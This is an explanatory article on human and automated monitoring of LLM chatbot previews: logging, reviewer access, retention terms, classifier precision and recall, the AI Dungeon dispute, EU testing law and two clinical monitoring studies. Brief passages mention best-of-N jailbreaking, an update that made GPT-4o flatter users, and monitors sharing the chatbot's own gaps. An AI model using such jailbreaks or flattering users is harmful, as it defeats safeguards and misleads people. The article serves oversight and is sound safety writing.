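# Human monitoring and intervention during beta testing of large language model products

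## What a limited preview is for and what watching it involves

In a limited preview, also called a beta, a pilot or a research preview, a developer opens a product only to a chosen or capped group of people before deciding whether to offer it more widely. The products are chatbots and AI agents, which also operate other software, for instance to book a flight. Both run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. During the preview, the developer records what people ask and how the product responds, has people read some of those records, steps in when something goes wrong, and changes the product.

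Companies usually start small because they cannot predict everything users will do. When OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside companies in 2020, it chose a private beta over general availability, saying it could not anticipate every consequence. It also offered access to the model as a service instead of publishing it, because a company cannot adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes how the company prepared its AI search service, gives a similar reason for using a waiting list. Admitting fewer people at first lets the company learn how they use and misuse the product before a broader release.

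A preview does not replace the other ways of finding faults. In an automated test, the developer gives the model a fixed set of questions and a program scores the answers. Such tests are cheap, and engineers can repeat them on every new version, but they cover only what somebody thought to ask. After nearly two years of running GPT-3 as a service, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that the published test sets often did not reflect the risks it met in practice. Some tested one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, or prompts in a style that real users seldom use. Developers can make the tests more lifelike. Microsoft had a program play the user in simulated conversations and another model label the results, with people checking the labels. The conversations still started from templates that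 its experts had written.

In red teaming, a developer engages experts to provoke failures. Microsoft distinguishes this from measurement. A red teamer who extracts a dangerous answer on the fortieth attempt has shown that the failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary customer would run into it. In a preview, ordinary customers chosen by the developer use the product. After full release, far more customers use it, and the developer no longer chooses them. Monitoring continues, but each reviewer has many more conversations to read.

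### One faulty reply, from record to decision

Watching a preview consists of six tasks that the developer repeats throughout: recording, finding, judging, intervening, patching, and deciding on access. An invented case shows how they connect.

Suppose a maker of cleaning products gives 2,000 customers early access to a chatbot for household advice. One customer asks how to get mould off her shower wall, and the chatbot recommends bleach. She asks about limescale, and it recommends vinegar. Both answers are sound. Then she asks whether she can do the two jobs at once, and the chatbot replies that this will save her time, even though bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas.

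Each of her messages, with the reply to it, is a turn. The three turns make up a session, a continuous conversation whose turns the model can see together. Before her first message, the model received a system prompt (Microsoft calls it a "metaprompt"), the developer's standing instructions, which told it to keep answers short and friendly. The company's software stores the whole session as a chat log, together with the model version and settings that produced it. These last two details are easy to neglect, but without them an engineer who tries to reproduce the fault a week later may be testing a different product, because developers change a preview often. Microsoft said it was making changes daily.

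Next, somebody has to find the log. Customers, reviewers and classifiers can all set a flag, a mark that a session needs attention. Classifiers are automated programs that score a message, session or action for a given kind of problem. The company runs one for violence and one for self-harm, and both give this session a low score because nothing in it resembles either problem. The fault therefore lowers the system's recall, the share of real problems that a classifier flags, but doesn't affect its precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real problems. The customer flags the session herself when she notices the smell, opens a window and presses the thumbs-down button. If she had just closed the app, probably nobody would have read the log.

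A reviewer opens the log the next morning. She needs all three turns to judge it, because the last reply on its own looks like a harmless remark about saving time. She rates the fault as serious and searches the other logs for the same advice. She finds it in four of the 4,000 sessions so far, including this one. The prevalence (the share of sessions with the problem) is therefore at least one in a thousand, since the search may have missed some.

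The reviewer now intervenes by writing to the four customers and having the chatbot decline questions about combining products. Meanwhile, engineers prepare a patch, a change to a running product that corrects its behaviour. Their patch adds one line to the system prompt. They test it on the four saved sessions and then run a shadow replay, in which the new version answers real requests without users seeing its answers. The answers to a day's worth of requests look fine, so they put the patch live. Over the weekend, customers complain that the chatbot will no longer discuss bleach at all. The company does a rollback, a return to the earlier version of the model or its settings. This also restores the original fault, so the temporary block on questions about combining products has to stay on while the engineers look for a narrower wording.

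The last task is deciding whether to give more people access. Before the preview began, the company set a launch gate, a threshold that a version must meet before more people get it. Reviewers must read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no dangerous advice. The current version has not met this threshold, so the group stays at 2,000.

Companies divide the work differently. Microsoft groups it under identifying, measuring and mitigating harms. OpenAI listed five strategies in 2022, including small pilots of unfamiliar uses, caps on how much text a customer can generate, and detailed reviews after an incident.

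### Watching live and reading afterwards

The reviewer in the example read the session about a day after the customer mixed the chemicals. She was doing after-the-fact review, which means reading a chat log once the session, or part of it, is over. In live supervision, a person watches the session as it happens and can stop it or step in. A live supervisor could have sent a warning within a minute, or held back the reply if the product let her approve replies before they went out.

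A person monitoring live sessions can follow only a few at a time and has seconds to decide whether a reply is bad enough to interrupt. She therefore needs stop criteria, written in advance, that specify when she must interrupt. Someone who reviews the logs afterward cannot prevent harm in those sessions, but she can take an hour over a hard case, ask a colleague and compare it with similar logs. She can also read a sample to estimate how common a fault is.

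Automated blocking falls between the two. Microsoft described classifiers that could withhold a reply, change the topic or send the user to ordinary web search during a session. This is not live supervision in the sense above, because no person needs to be watching. It also works only for the kinds of problem that someone has built a classifier for, and the household chatbot had no classifier for chemistry.

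Public accounts of staff watching chatbot sessions live come mainly from clinical trials. For consumer products, companies describe a combination of classifiers and selective reading. OpenAI says a limited number of authorised staff and contractors may open a user's conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support and troubleshooting, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read a subset of chats with Gemini, its AI assistant, decide whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. By default, employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, cannot read consumer conversations unless the user shares one as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into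 my chats with Claude* adds an exception for users who let the company use their chats to improve the model.

None of these statements mentions employees watching users' conversations live. This is decent evidence that live monitoring isn't normal at scale, but weaker evidence about small previews, because privacy notices cover products with very many users. A company testing a new chatbot on fifty invited people could have an engineer watch every session, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

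When consumer products call for live human attention, the customer often provides it. In its notice, Google tells users to "supervise Gemini's web browsing and tasks closely and interrupt if needed." When OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for cases in which an agent may have misread its instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the system may then pause or stop the conversation, and the user reviews it and decides how to proceed.

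There is no settled standard for how much of this monitoring a developer should do. A centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the research on monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents.

### Three earlier releases

Developers released chatbots and language models to learn from the public well before the current generation of products. Three cases differ sharply in who had access and what the developer could see.

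The first had no limited group. In March 2016 Microsoft put an experimental chatbot, Tay, on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company unveiled Tay on Wednesday, 23 March, and that by Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay's replies were public, so outsiders could find the faults as soon as Microsoft's staff could. Microsoft responded by taking the chatbot offline.

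OpenAI's private beta of GPT-3 was much more guarded. It opened on 11 June 2020 as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). An API is an interface that lets other companies' programs send text to the model and get text back. Organisations that had tried it before launch included Reddit, the chatbot maker Replika and the Middlebury Institute, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. OpenAI did much of its checking before a customer's application could go live, asking how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It cut off access for uses such as harassment and spam.

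OpenAI learned things from the beta that its planning had missed. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it detected and stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but found in a pilot that the cap had little effect on how often people broke its rules. In response, it built classifiers for content such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm, which it also used to clean its training data. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and attributed the step to new safety features, including a free content filter for developers.

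By then, "private beta" had long since stopped meaning a small one. In March 2021, when GPT-3 still had a waiting list, it was producing 4.5 billion words a day in more than 300 applications, according to an OpenAI figure reported in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Reading one day's output would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours.

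OpenAI (2022) called the version of ChatGPT that it launched on 30 November 2022 a "research preview", but it was free and had no waiting list. A limited preview is open only to a chosen or capped group, so by that definition this was a full release. According to a press account quoted by Simon Willison (2023), employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the service passed a million within five days. Many employees who had no direct part in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise that it had happened. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) repeats some estimates that the service had reached 100 million users by January 2023.

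OpenAI monitored the ChatGPT preview largely through its users. An automated filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, but the company expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some that was safe. It asked users to report these errors and bad replies through the interface, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for the most useful feedback. Changes soon followed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 15 December 2022 list fewer refusals and a daily message cap for some users, who could extend their access by giving feedback. The 9 January 2023 entry lists better factual accuracy and a button to stop a reply midway, and the 30 January entry lists further improvements in factual accuracy and mathematics. Each entry is only a line or two per change, and none reports how often the model was wrong before or after an upgrade.

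## Recording conversations and deciding who may read them

The reviewer in the bleach case could trace the fault because the company had stored all three turns, the model version, and its settings. Before the first customer logs in, a developer decides what to store, how long to keep it, and who may read it. Restricting storage and access protects customers but also limits what a reviewer can find out.

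### What a log has to hold

To trace a fault and reproduce it, engineers need seven things.

| What the log holds | What staff cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| The full session, marked to show who wrote each part | Whether an earlier turn led to the bad reply, and whether the user or the model raised the subject |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test runs on the same product |
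| System prompt | Whether the developer's own instructions caused the fault |
| Retrieved documents: texts that the software looked up and passed to the model | Whether the model invented an error or copied it |
| Tool calls: commands that the model sent to other software, and the results | Whether the product did what it told the user it had done |
| Classifier scores | Whether the classifiers missed the fault, or flagged it and nobody acted |
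| User feedback | Whether the user noticed, and what she objected to |

Suppose the household chatbot can also look up the company's product sheets. A customer asks whether she can use the limescale remover on a marble shelf, and the chatbot says she can. The remover is acidic and etches the stone. The log holds everything in the table except the product sheet. Engineers ask the same version the same question twenty times and get the right answer every time, so they attribute the wrong answer to chance and close the case.

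The chatbot had found an old sheet for an acid-free formula sold under the same name and copied it correctly. A colleague replaced that sheet the next morning. If the log had included the sheet, the engineers would have found the cause in minutes. They could also have searched for every other session that used it and warned those customers.

A complete log can reveal a great deal about a person. Google says it collects, among other things, Gemini's "thinking steps", material from connected apps and debugging information. Depending on the features in use, it can also collect contacts, call logs, screen captures and cookies containing the user's website log-in information.

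### What each protection hides from reviewers

In February 2023, Microsoft learned that users object when they find out late that staff read their messages. Testers of Bing Chat, its new search chatbot, were reporting bizarre replies at the time. According to Computing's *Microsoft staff can read Bing chatbot messages*, a spokesman told The Telegraph that the company used "both automated and manual reviews of prompts" to deal with inappropriate behaviour. He called this common practice in search and said that Microsoft's privacy statement disclosed it. But Microsoft had only just added two notes about people processing chatbot data to the statement, after the first testers had begun chatting.

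Telling users at the outset that reviewers may read their conversations is fairer, though it probably changes what they type. Google and Microsoft both advise people to leave out confidential information. If users follow that advice, reviewers will see fewer frank conversations about illness or debt, where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

Letting users refuse review leaves a different gap, because reviewers can't see the faults those users encounter. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 household customers refuse, and everyone uses the chatbot equally often. If a fault occurs in one session in 1,000 among those who agreed and five in 1,000 among those who refused, reviewers will estimate its prevalence at 0.1 per cent. The true figure is 0.22 per cent, and they can't correct the error by reading more of the logs they may open. A developer can make consent a condition of joining the preview, but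 then it tests the product only on people willing to have their conversations read.

Removing personal data makes reading less intrusive. Microsoft said it pseudonymised Bing data, which means replacing a person's identity with a code. If the code stays the same, a reviewer can still tell that one person asked the same question in five sessions. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a contractor who finds dangerous advice cannot write to the person who received it, the way the reviewer did in the bleach case. Deleting details from the text can also hide the fault. A dose of paracetamol that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a three-year-old, so a reviewer cannot judge the answer if software has removed the age.

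Developers can also restrict who opens the logs. OpenAI requires security and privacy training before anyone can access user content, and it monitors and records all access. But the few people with permission may not include specialists such as chemists or paediatricians. Microsoft told The Telegraph in 2023 that only its own employees had access to user data. It now says that outside research organisations can help review conversation logs from Copilot, its current assistant, for instance to study how people look for extremist content.

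Short storage periods limit the harm from a leak, but they also limit how far back the company can investigate. If it deletes logs after 30 days and learns of a fault on day 45, it cannot count the earliest cases or identify the customers they affected.

### Consumer terms at four companies

The big developers' published terms combine these protections in different ways, though a small preview may have its own terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets separate retention periods for ordinary chats, flagged chats and feedback. The other three companies draw fewer distinctions.

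| Company and product | Ordinary storage | Exceptions | What the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with the "Keep activity" setting off | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Review to improve products, but not review to protect users, Google or the public |
| Microsoft, Copilot | 18 months by default; users can delete sooner | None stated for reviewed chats | Use of chats for training, but not human review |
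| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until 30 days at most after the user deletes a chat | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already de-identified the chat | Use of chats to improve models, but not access for abuse investigations or legal matters |
| Anthropic, Claude | Until 30 days at most after the user deletes a chat | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; two years for flagged chats; five years for feedback | Use of chats for training, but not access to enforce the usage policy |

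None of the four lets consumers ensure that no human will read their chats. Deleting a chat does not always remove the reviewers' copy. Google, for example, keeps reviewed chats even after users delete their activity.

The companies also differ in how they ask for permission. Anthropic (2025) told existing users that after 8 October 2025 they could not keep using Claude until they chose whether to allow training on their chats.

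Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years but the classifier scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, staff may know that a classifier flagged a session but have no text to check the flag against, so they can no longer measure the classifier's precision on those sessions.

### Customers whose conversations the developer does not keep

Business customers can often negotiate much stricter terms. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs of API requests for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. Approved customers can instead have zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, its staff then have no customer content to review, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Under similar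 agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results but not the text.

Automated checks can still run before the text is discarded, but OpenAI says its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction on its own. They can therefore miss misuse spread over many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for most customers that previously had zero retention. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read the stored text, for instance after an automated flag, and they cannot alter the record of their access.

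Many regulated companies found that hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing an alternative with early customers in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related sessions, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity. Later in the year, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, in which flags go directly to the customer and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's security team is then responsible for staffing the alert queue.

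In its documentation for customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. The new designs are also meant mainly to detect misuse, and the customer who asked about bleach and vinegar was not misusing the product. A developer that previews a product with zero-retention customers will learn of faults that arise in ordinary use only if those customers report them.

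### The AI Dungeon dispute

AI Dungeon shows how badly things can go when a company rushes to start reading users' private conversations. In this text adventure game from the Utah start-up Latitude, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model in the summer of 2020, according to *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021).

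Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Latitude acted first. In Simonite's report, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed scenes like these among the stories players had published and approached OpenAI. In both accounts, OpenAI then pressured Latitude. Latitude says it could either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence.

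Latitude built its own filter and turned it on in April 2021 as a test, without telling players. The filter flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player who could not have her character hug her children goodbye before work. Staff read flagged stories to check the filter. They stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they might also read the player's other private stories.

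That procedure is defensible in principle, but it relied on a filter with poor precision, so innocent players had good reason to expect a stranger to read their stories. Some of those stories were very private. One player told Vice that she used the game to work through her experience of sexual abuse as a child. The game's rating in Google's app store had been as high as 4.8, and Utah Business reported that it fell to 2.6.

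Latitude also banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. Community members later discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but says it then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. The game had therefore produced some of the offending passages unprompted, and Latitude had banned players for text they did not write. A reviewer needs a log that separates the player's words from the model's to catch that mistake.

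Players' fear of exposure proved justified. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* says that an outsider got into its systems between 15 and 19 April. On 27 May, the company learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor working for a supplier of OpenAI's data-labelling vendor. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children, and Latitude says it did not know OpenAI had shared the stories. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into the story, and disconnecting a chat from its account does not remove such details.

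Latitude stopped its manual moderation in August 2021. Staff now read a player's unpublished content only when the player gives permission for support or submits it as feedback, according to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* This change restored players' privacy but left Latitude dependent on them again to report faults.

### Legal rules on testing with real users

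The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for testing on the public, but they cover only high-risk systems. For software, these are mostly systems with uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A chatbot that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but the household chatbot would not, even if it gave dangerous advice about bleach.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a developer test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. The developer must write a plan covering the test's aims, places, participants, duration and monitoring. Under the text adopted in 2024, the developer also needs approval from a national authority and may test for up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so an applicant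 whom a chatbot wrongly rejects must be able to re-enter the process.

Article 61 requires participants to consent before the test, after learning its purpose, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. If this means deleting a log, the developer may lose its only record of a fault.

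The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Previously, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, real-world testing was open only to systems that were high-risk because of their purpose. The European Union's *Article 60* now also covers AI in certain regulated products, and *Article 60a* (2026) lets member states allow tests for a further group. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the wider testing rules from 2 August. The main obligations for high-risk systems come later, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

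Calling a product a beta does not exempt it from the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) excludes real-world testing from that exemption. Offering customers a free preview may count as placing the product on the market, because the Act's definition includes supply without payment.

Data-protection law applies to the household chatbot as well. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for storing and reading chats that contain personal data, and consent is one of several. Google relies on its contract with the user when it processes chats to answer questions. It relies on "legitimate interests" when it uses them to improve its models and review suspicious interactions. This basis requires the company to weigh its reasons against the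 user's rights and lets the user object. Google asks for consent in narrower cases, such as using audio recordings to improve its services.

A company running a small preview can ask every user for consent at sign-up, but consent to take part in a test under Article 61 is legally separate from consent to the use of personal data. The GDPR also restricts the use of information about health or sex life, for which a company usually needs explicit consent or another specific ground. Consent at sign-up covers only the person who gives it. If a user asks how to help a neighbour with depression, the log will contain information about the health of the neighbour, who has not been asked for consent.

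## Finding and judging the conversations a person should see

Once a company has stored its logs and decided who may open them, it has to choose which ones to read. The household company could read all of them at first, since one full-time reviewer spending three minutes on each of its 4,000 sessions would finish in five weeks. At the same rate, a million sessions would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 people reading for a year. A company with a larger product therefore has to select which sessions to read, and every method of selection misses some kinds of fault.

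### Ways of choosing what people read

In a random sample, every session has the same chance of selection, so reviewers can estimate how common a fault is from what they find. They don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, so they also notice common faults that nobody predicted. They will probably miss rare faults unless the sample is large. If reviewers at the household company had read a random 200 of the 4,000 sessions, there would have been an 81 per cent chance that they saw none of the four with dangerous advice about bleach and vinegar.

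Thumbs-down buttons and written reports lead reviewers to sessions that displeased someone. They cost little and often reveal needless refusals and errors that users can check for themselves. But users rarely report mistakes they don't notice, such as a wrong dose stated confidently, or answers they were glad to get, such as instructions they persuaded a chatbot to give for opening a neighbour's lock. Positive feedback can also mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025 with an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

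Classifiers can score every session within seconds, whether or not the user complains, but only for the kinds of problems they were built to find. Classifiers that check each message separately also miss problems that appear only across several messages or sessions.

A company can also use a general language model as a judge, giving it a whole session and a written description of the fault and asking whether the session fits the description. This is slower and more expensive than a small classifier, but nobody has to collect training examples first. The morning after the bleach case, the household company could write two sentences about dangerous mixtures and have a model check every stored log by the afternoon. A judge can still miss whatever its instructions leave out. It may also have the same gaps as the chatbot, especially if the company built both on the same model, and a judge that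 has not learned that vinegar and bleach produce chlorine will pass the chatbot's answer as helpful.

All of these methods need luck, a complaint or a description of the fault. Grouping similar conversations lets analysts look for things that nobody has described. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, also called Clio. A language model first extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. The software converts one of these attributes into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the conversations into groups around common centres. A model then summarises each group. Because there are many groups, the software arranges them in levels, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to requests for help with a dark comedy. She can also sort the groups by language or number of turns.

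Clio would help a company learn what people are doing with its preview. If several hundred customers started asking the household chatbot about their pets' illnesses, a group on that subject would appear even if nobody had thought to search for it. Clio is much less suited to finding four bad answers, because it groups conversations by topic. Right and wrong answers about limescale would go in the same group, and the summary may not mention either.

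The privacy protections widen that gap. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes them. The first model is instructed to leave out personal details, another grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the software removes groups with few chats or few users. The paper gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 chats, which would keep analysts from seeing a group that contained only the four bleach sessions.

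### What rarity does to a good classifier

A classifier or judge will probably select most of the sessions that people read, because it can check every session. When the problem is rare, even an accurate classifier or judge produces many false alarms.

Suppose a product has had 1,000,000 sessions and 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent) contain a serious problem. A classifier with a recall of 95 per cent flags 950 of these and misses 50. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless sessions, it adds 9,990 false flags. Reviewers then receive 10,940 flags, of which only 8.7 per cent are real (the classifier's precision). At three minutes each, reading them would take 547 hours. If the million sessions arrived in a single day, about 68 people would have to read for eight hours to keep up.

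The false flags outnumber the true ones because far more sessions are harmless. If 1 per cent of sessions had the problem instead of 0.1 per cent, the same classifier would have a precision of 49 per cent. Precision therefore depends on the users as well as the classifier, so a figure from one group may not hold for another.

Classifiers usually give a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a conversation is flagged. The middle row below shows the case just described. The other two rows use assumed but plausible rates for a looser and a stricter threshold.

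| Threshold | Recall | Harmless sessions flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision | Problems missed | Reading hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 10 | 2,547 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 50 | 547 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% | 200 | 90 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 150 more problems, with about three extra hours of reading for each. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds another 40, with 50 extra hours for each. It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of problem, because 50 hours of reading is easy to justify for finding someone in danger but hard to justify for finding a rude reply.

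A company can reduce the reading by having a language model check the flags before people do. If the model keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and discards 90 per cent of the false ones, reviewers have about 1,900 sessions to read, nearly half of which contain real problems. Reading them takes 95 hours. The model also discards about 48 real problems, which nearly doubles the original 50 missed.

A better classifier can sometimes cut the false flags without that loss. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for images of child abuse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that, in early tests with partner organisations, the classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. Each flagged image was therefore about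 twice as likely to be abusive. The reduction matters at OpenAI's scale, since its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. But finding the same number of abusive images doesn't establish how many went undetected.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the flagged sessions, but the missed problems are in sessions nobody opened. In the middle row, 50 problems are spread over 989,060 unflagged sessions. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding none, so finding none does not show that the classifier catches everything. A better check is to plant sessions with known problems and count how many the classifier flags, although the classifier may do better on planted cases than on real ones.

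Outsiders sometimes find failures that a company cannot detect from its own flags. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teenagers' version of ChatGPT often warned parents late, or not at all, about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*.

### Ten alerts in a mental-health pilot

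Between September and November 2025, Spring Health, a US mental-health company, tested an early chatbot on 125 adults with at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company monitored it. Participants installed the app through TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions, and earned up to $50 a week for using it for an hour. They joined in three successive groups, and the company revised the chatbot between groups.

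A classifier checked the conversations as they happened for signs of possible harm to the user, to others or from others. The team had deliberately made it sensitive, like the loose threshold in the table. Over two weeks, ten participants triggered one alert each. A clinician read every flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to telephone the participant or call for emergency help. The clinician judged neither necessary in any of the cases.

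Five of the alerts were for self-harm, but none of these participants had expressed suicidal thoughts. They had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or had expressed a feeling that can accompany suicidal feelings, such as being a burden. The two alerts for harm to others came from hypothetical situations or the non-violent behaviour of third parties. The remaining three mostly reflected ordinary conflict with other people.

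None of the ten alerts in this pilot identified a person who needed a call, so precision by that standard was zero. Ten alerts is a small sample, and a classifier with a true precision of 26 per cent would still produce ten false alarms in a row about one time in twenty. The company had also made real emergencies unlikely by excluding anyone who reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was already in therapy. Among the general public, precision would probably be higher, and some of the alerts would be urgent. Graupensperger and colleagues, most of whom work for Spring Health, accept that somebody still has to test how the workload changes when higher-risk people take part. The pilot supports the more modest claim that clinicians could answer ten alerts promptly.

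The pilot provides no estimate of recall. That would require knowing how many participants were at risk, and the article reports no check of the conversations the classifier did not flag. Perhaps nobody was at risk, but the published results would look the same if the classifier had missed two people in danger. Participants held a median of seven sessions, which suggests around 900 sessions in total. A few clinicians could have read a substantial share of those, and a preview of this size is the best opportunity a company gets to do so.

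### A language model tested against clinicians

One way around the missing denominator is to test a tool on conversations for which people have already decided the right answers. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) did this for a tool called ASTRA at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. ASTRA is a language model, GPT-5-Chat, with instructions written by three licensed clinicians. It reads a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist and decides which of eight problems occur.

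Clinicians invented 100 conversations for the test. About half had 15 to 30 turns, and the rest had up to 60. The clinicians aimed to make half of the problems subtle, such as a user calling life pointless, and half obvious, such as a user describing a specific plan for suicide. Two people then rated every conversation independently, and a third settled any disagreements. ASTRA's results against these final ratings were as follows.

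| Problem | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User shows thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% |
| User shows thoughts of harming others | 94% | 89% |
| User flirts with the AI | 100% | 89% |
| User misuses the tool | 85% | 85% |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% | 100% |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 93% | 93% |
| AI flirts with the user | 94% | 100% |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% | 94% |

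ASTRA's overall accuracy was above 90 per cent for every problem, but this overstates how well it finds problems, because a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about every conversation without the problem. Recall, the share of real cases that a tool catches, is more informative. ASTRA recognised every user who hinted at self-harm but missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist handled such a hint badly. In a preview, that bad handling would be a fault in the company's own product. The test included only about 23 badly handled conversations, so the true recall for them could be anywhere between 54 and 90 per cent.

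Even the perfect scores may not hold in real use. About a fifth of the invented conversations contained signs of self-harm, far more than in most real products, which makes high precision easier to achieve. ASTRA raised no false alarms for self-harm on the remaining 80 or so, but with so few conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be 5 per cent. On the million sessions above, that rate would produce nearly 50,000 false flags.

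Szoke and colleagues warn that their findings don't show ASTRA is ready for real use. They also point out that a language model may give different verdicts on the same conversation across runs, and suggest running it several times and using the majority verdict.

### Reaching a verdict on a flagged session

After a session is flagged, a reviewer has to decide what is wrong with it and how much it matters. If she relies on her own sense of what is serious, her counts will change with her mood and won't be comparable with a colleague's, so a company needs written criteria with examples. The household company might use four levels of severity: unhelpful or rude; wrong but harmless; likely to damage property, like the advice to use an acidic cleaner on marble; and likely to injure someone. It could require reviewers to report anything at the most severe level within the hour and save the least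 severe for a weekly meeting.

Criteria also have to settle questions that reviewers may answer differently, such as whether to rate possible or actual harm. One reviewer may rate the bleach advice by the harm it could do, while another rates it lower if the customer replied that she was out of vinegar. Possible harm is the better measure for deciding what to fix, because the next customer may have both bleach and vinegar. New cases will also expose gaps in the criteria. After the first 50 conversations in the ASTRA study, a rater noticed that the instructions did not cover a user's mention of continuing abuse or neglect of a child, and the team added it.

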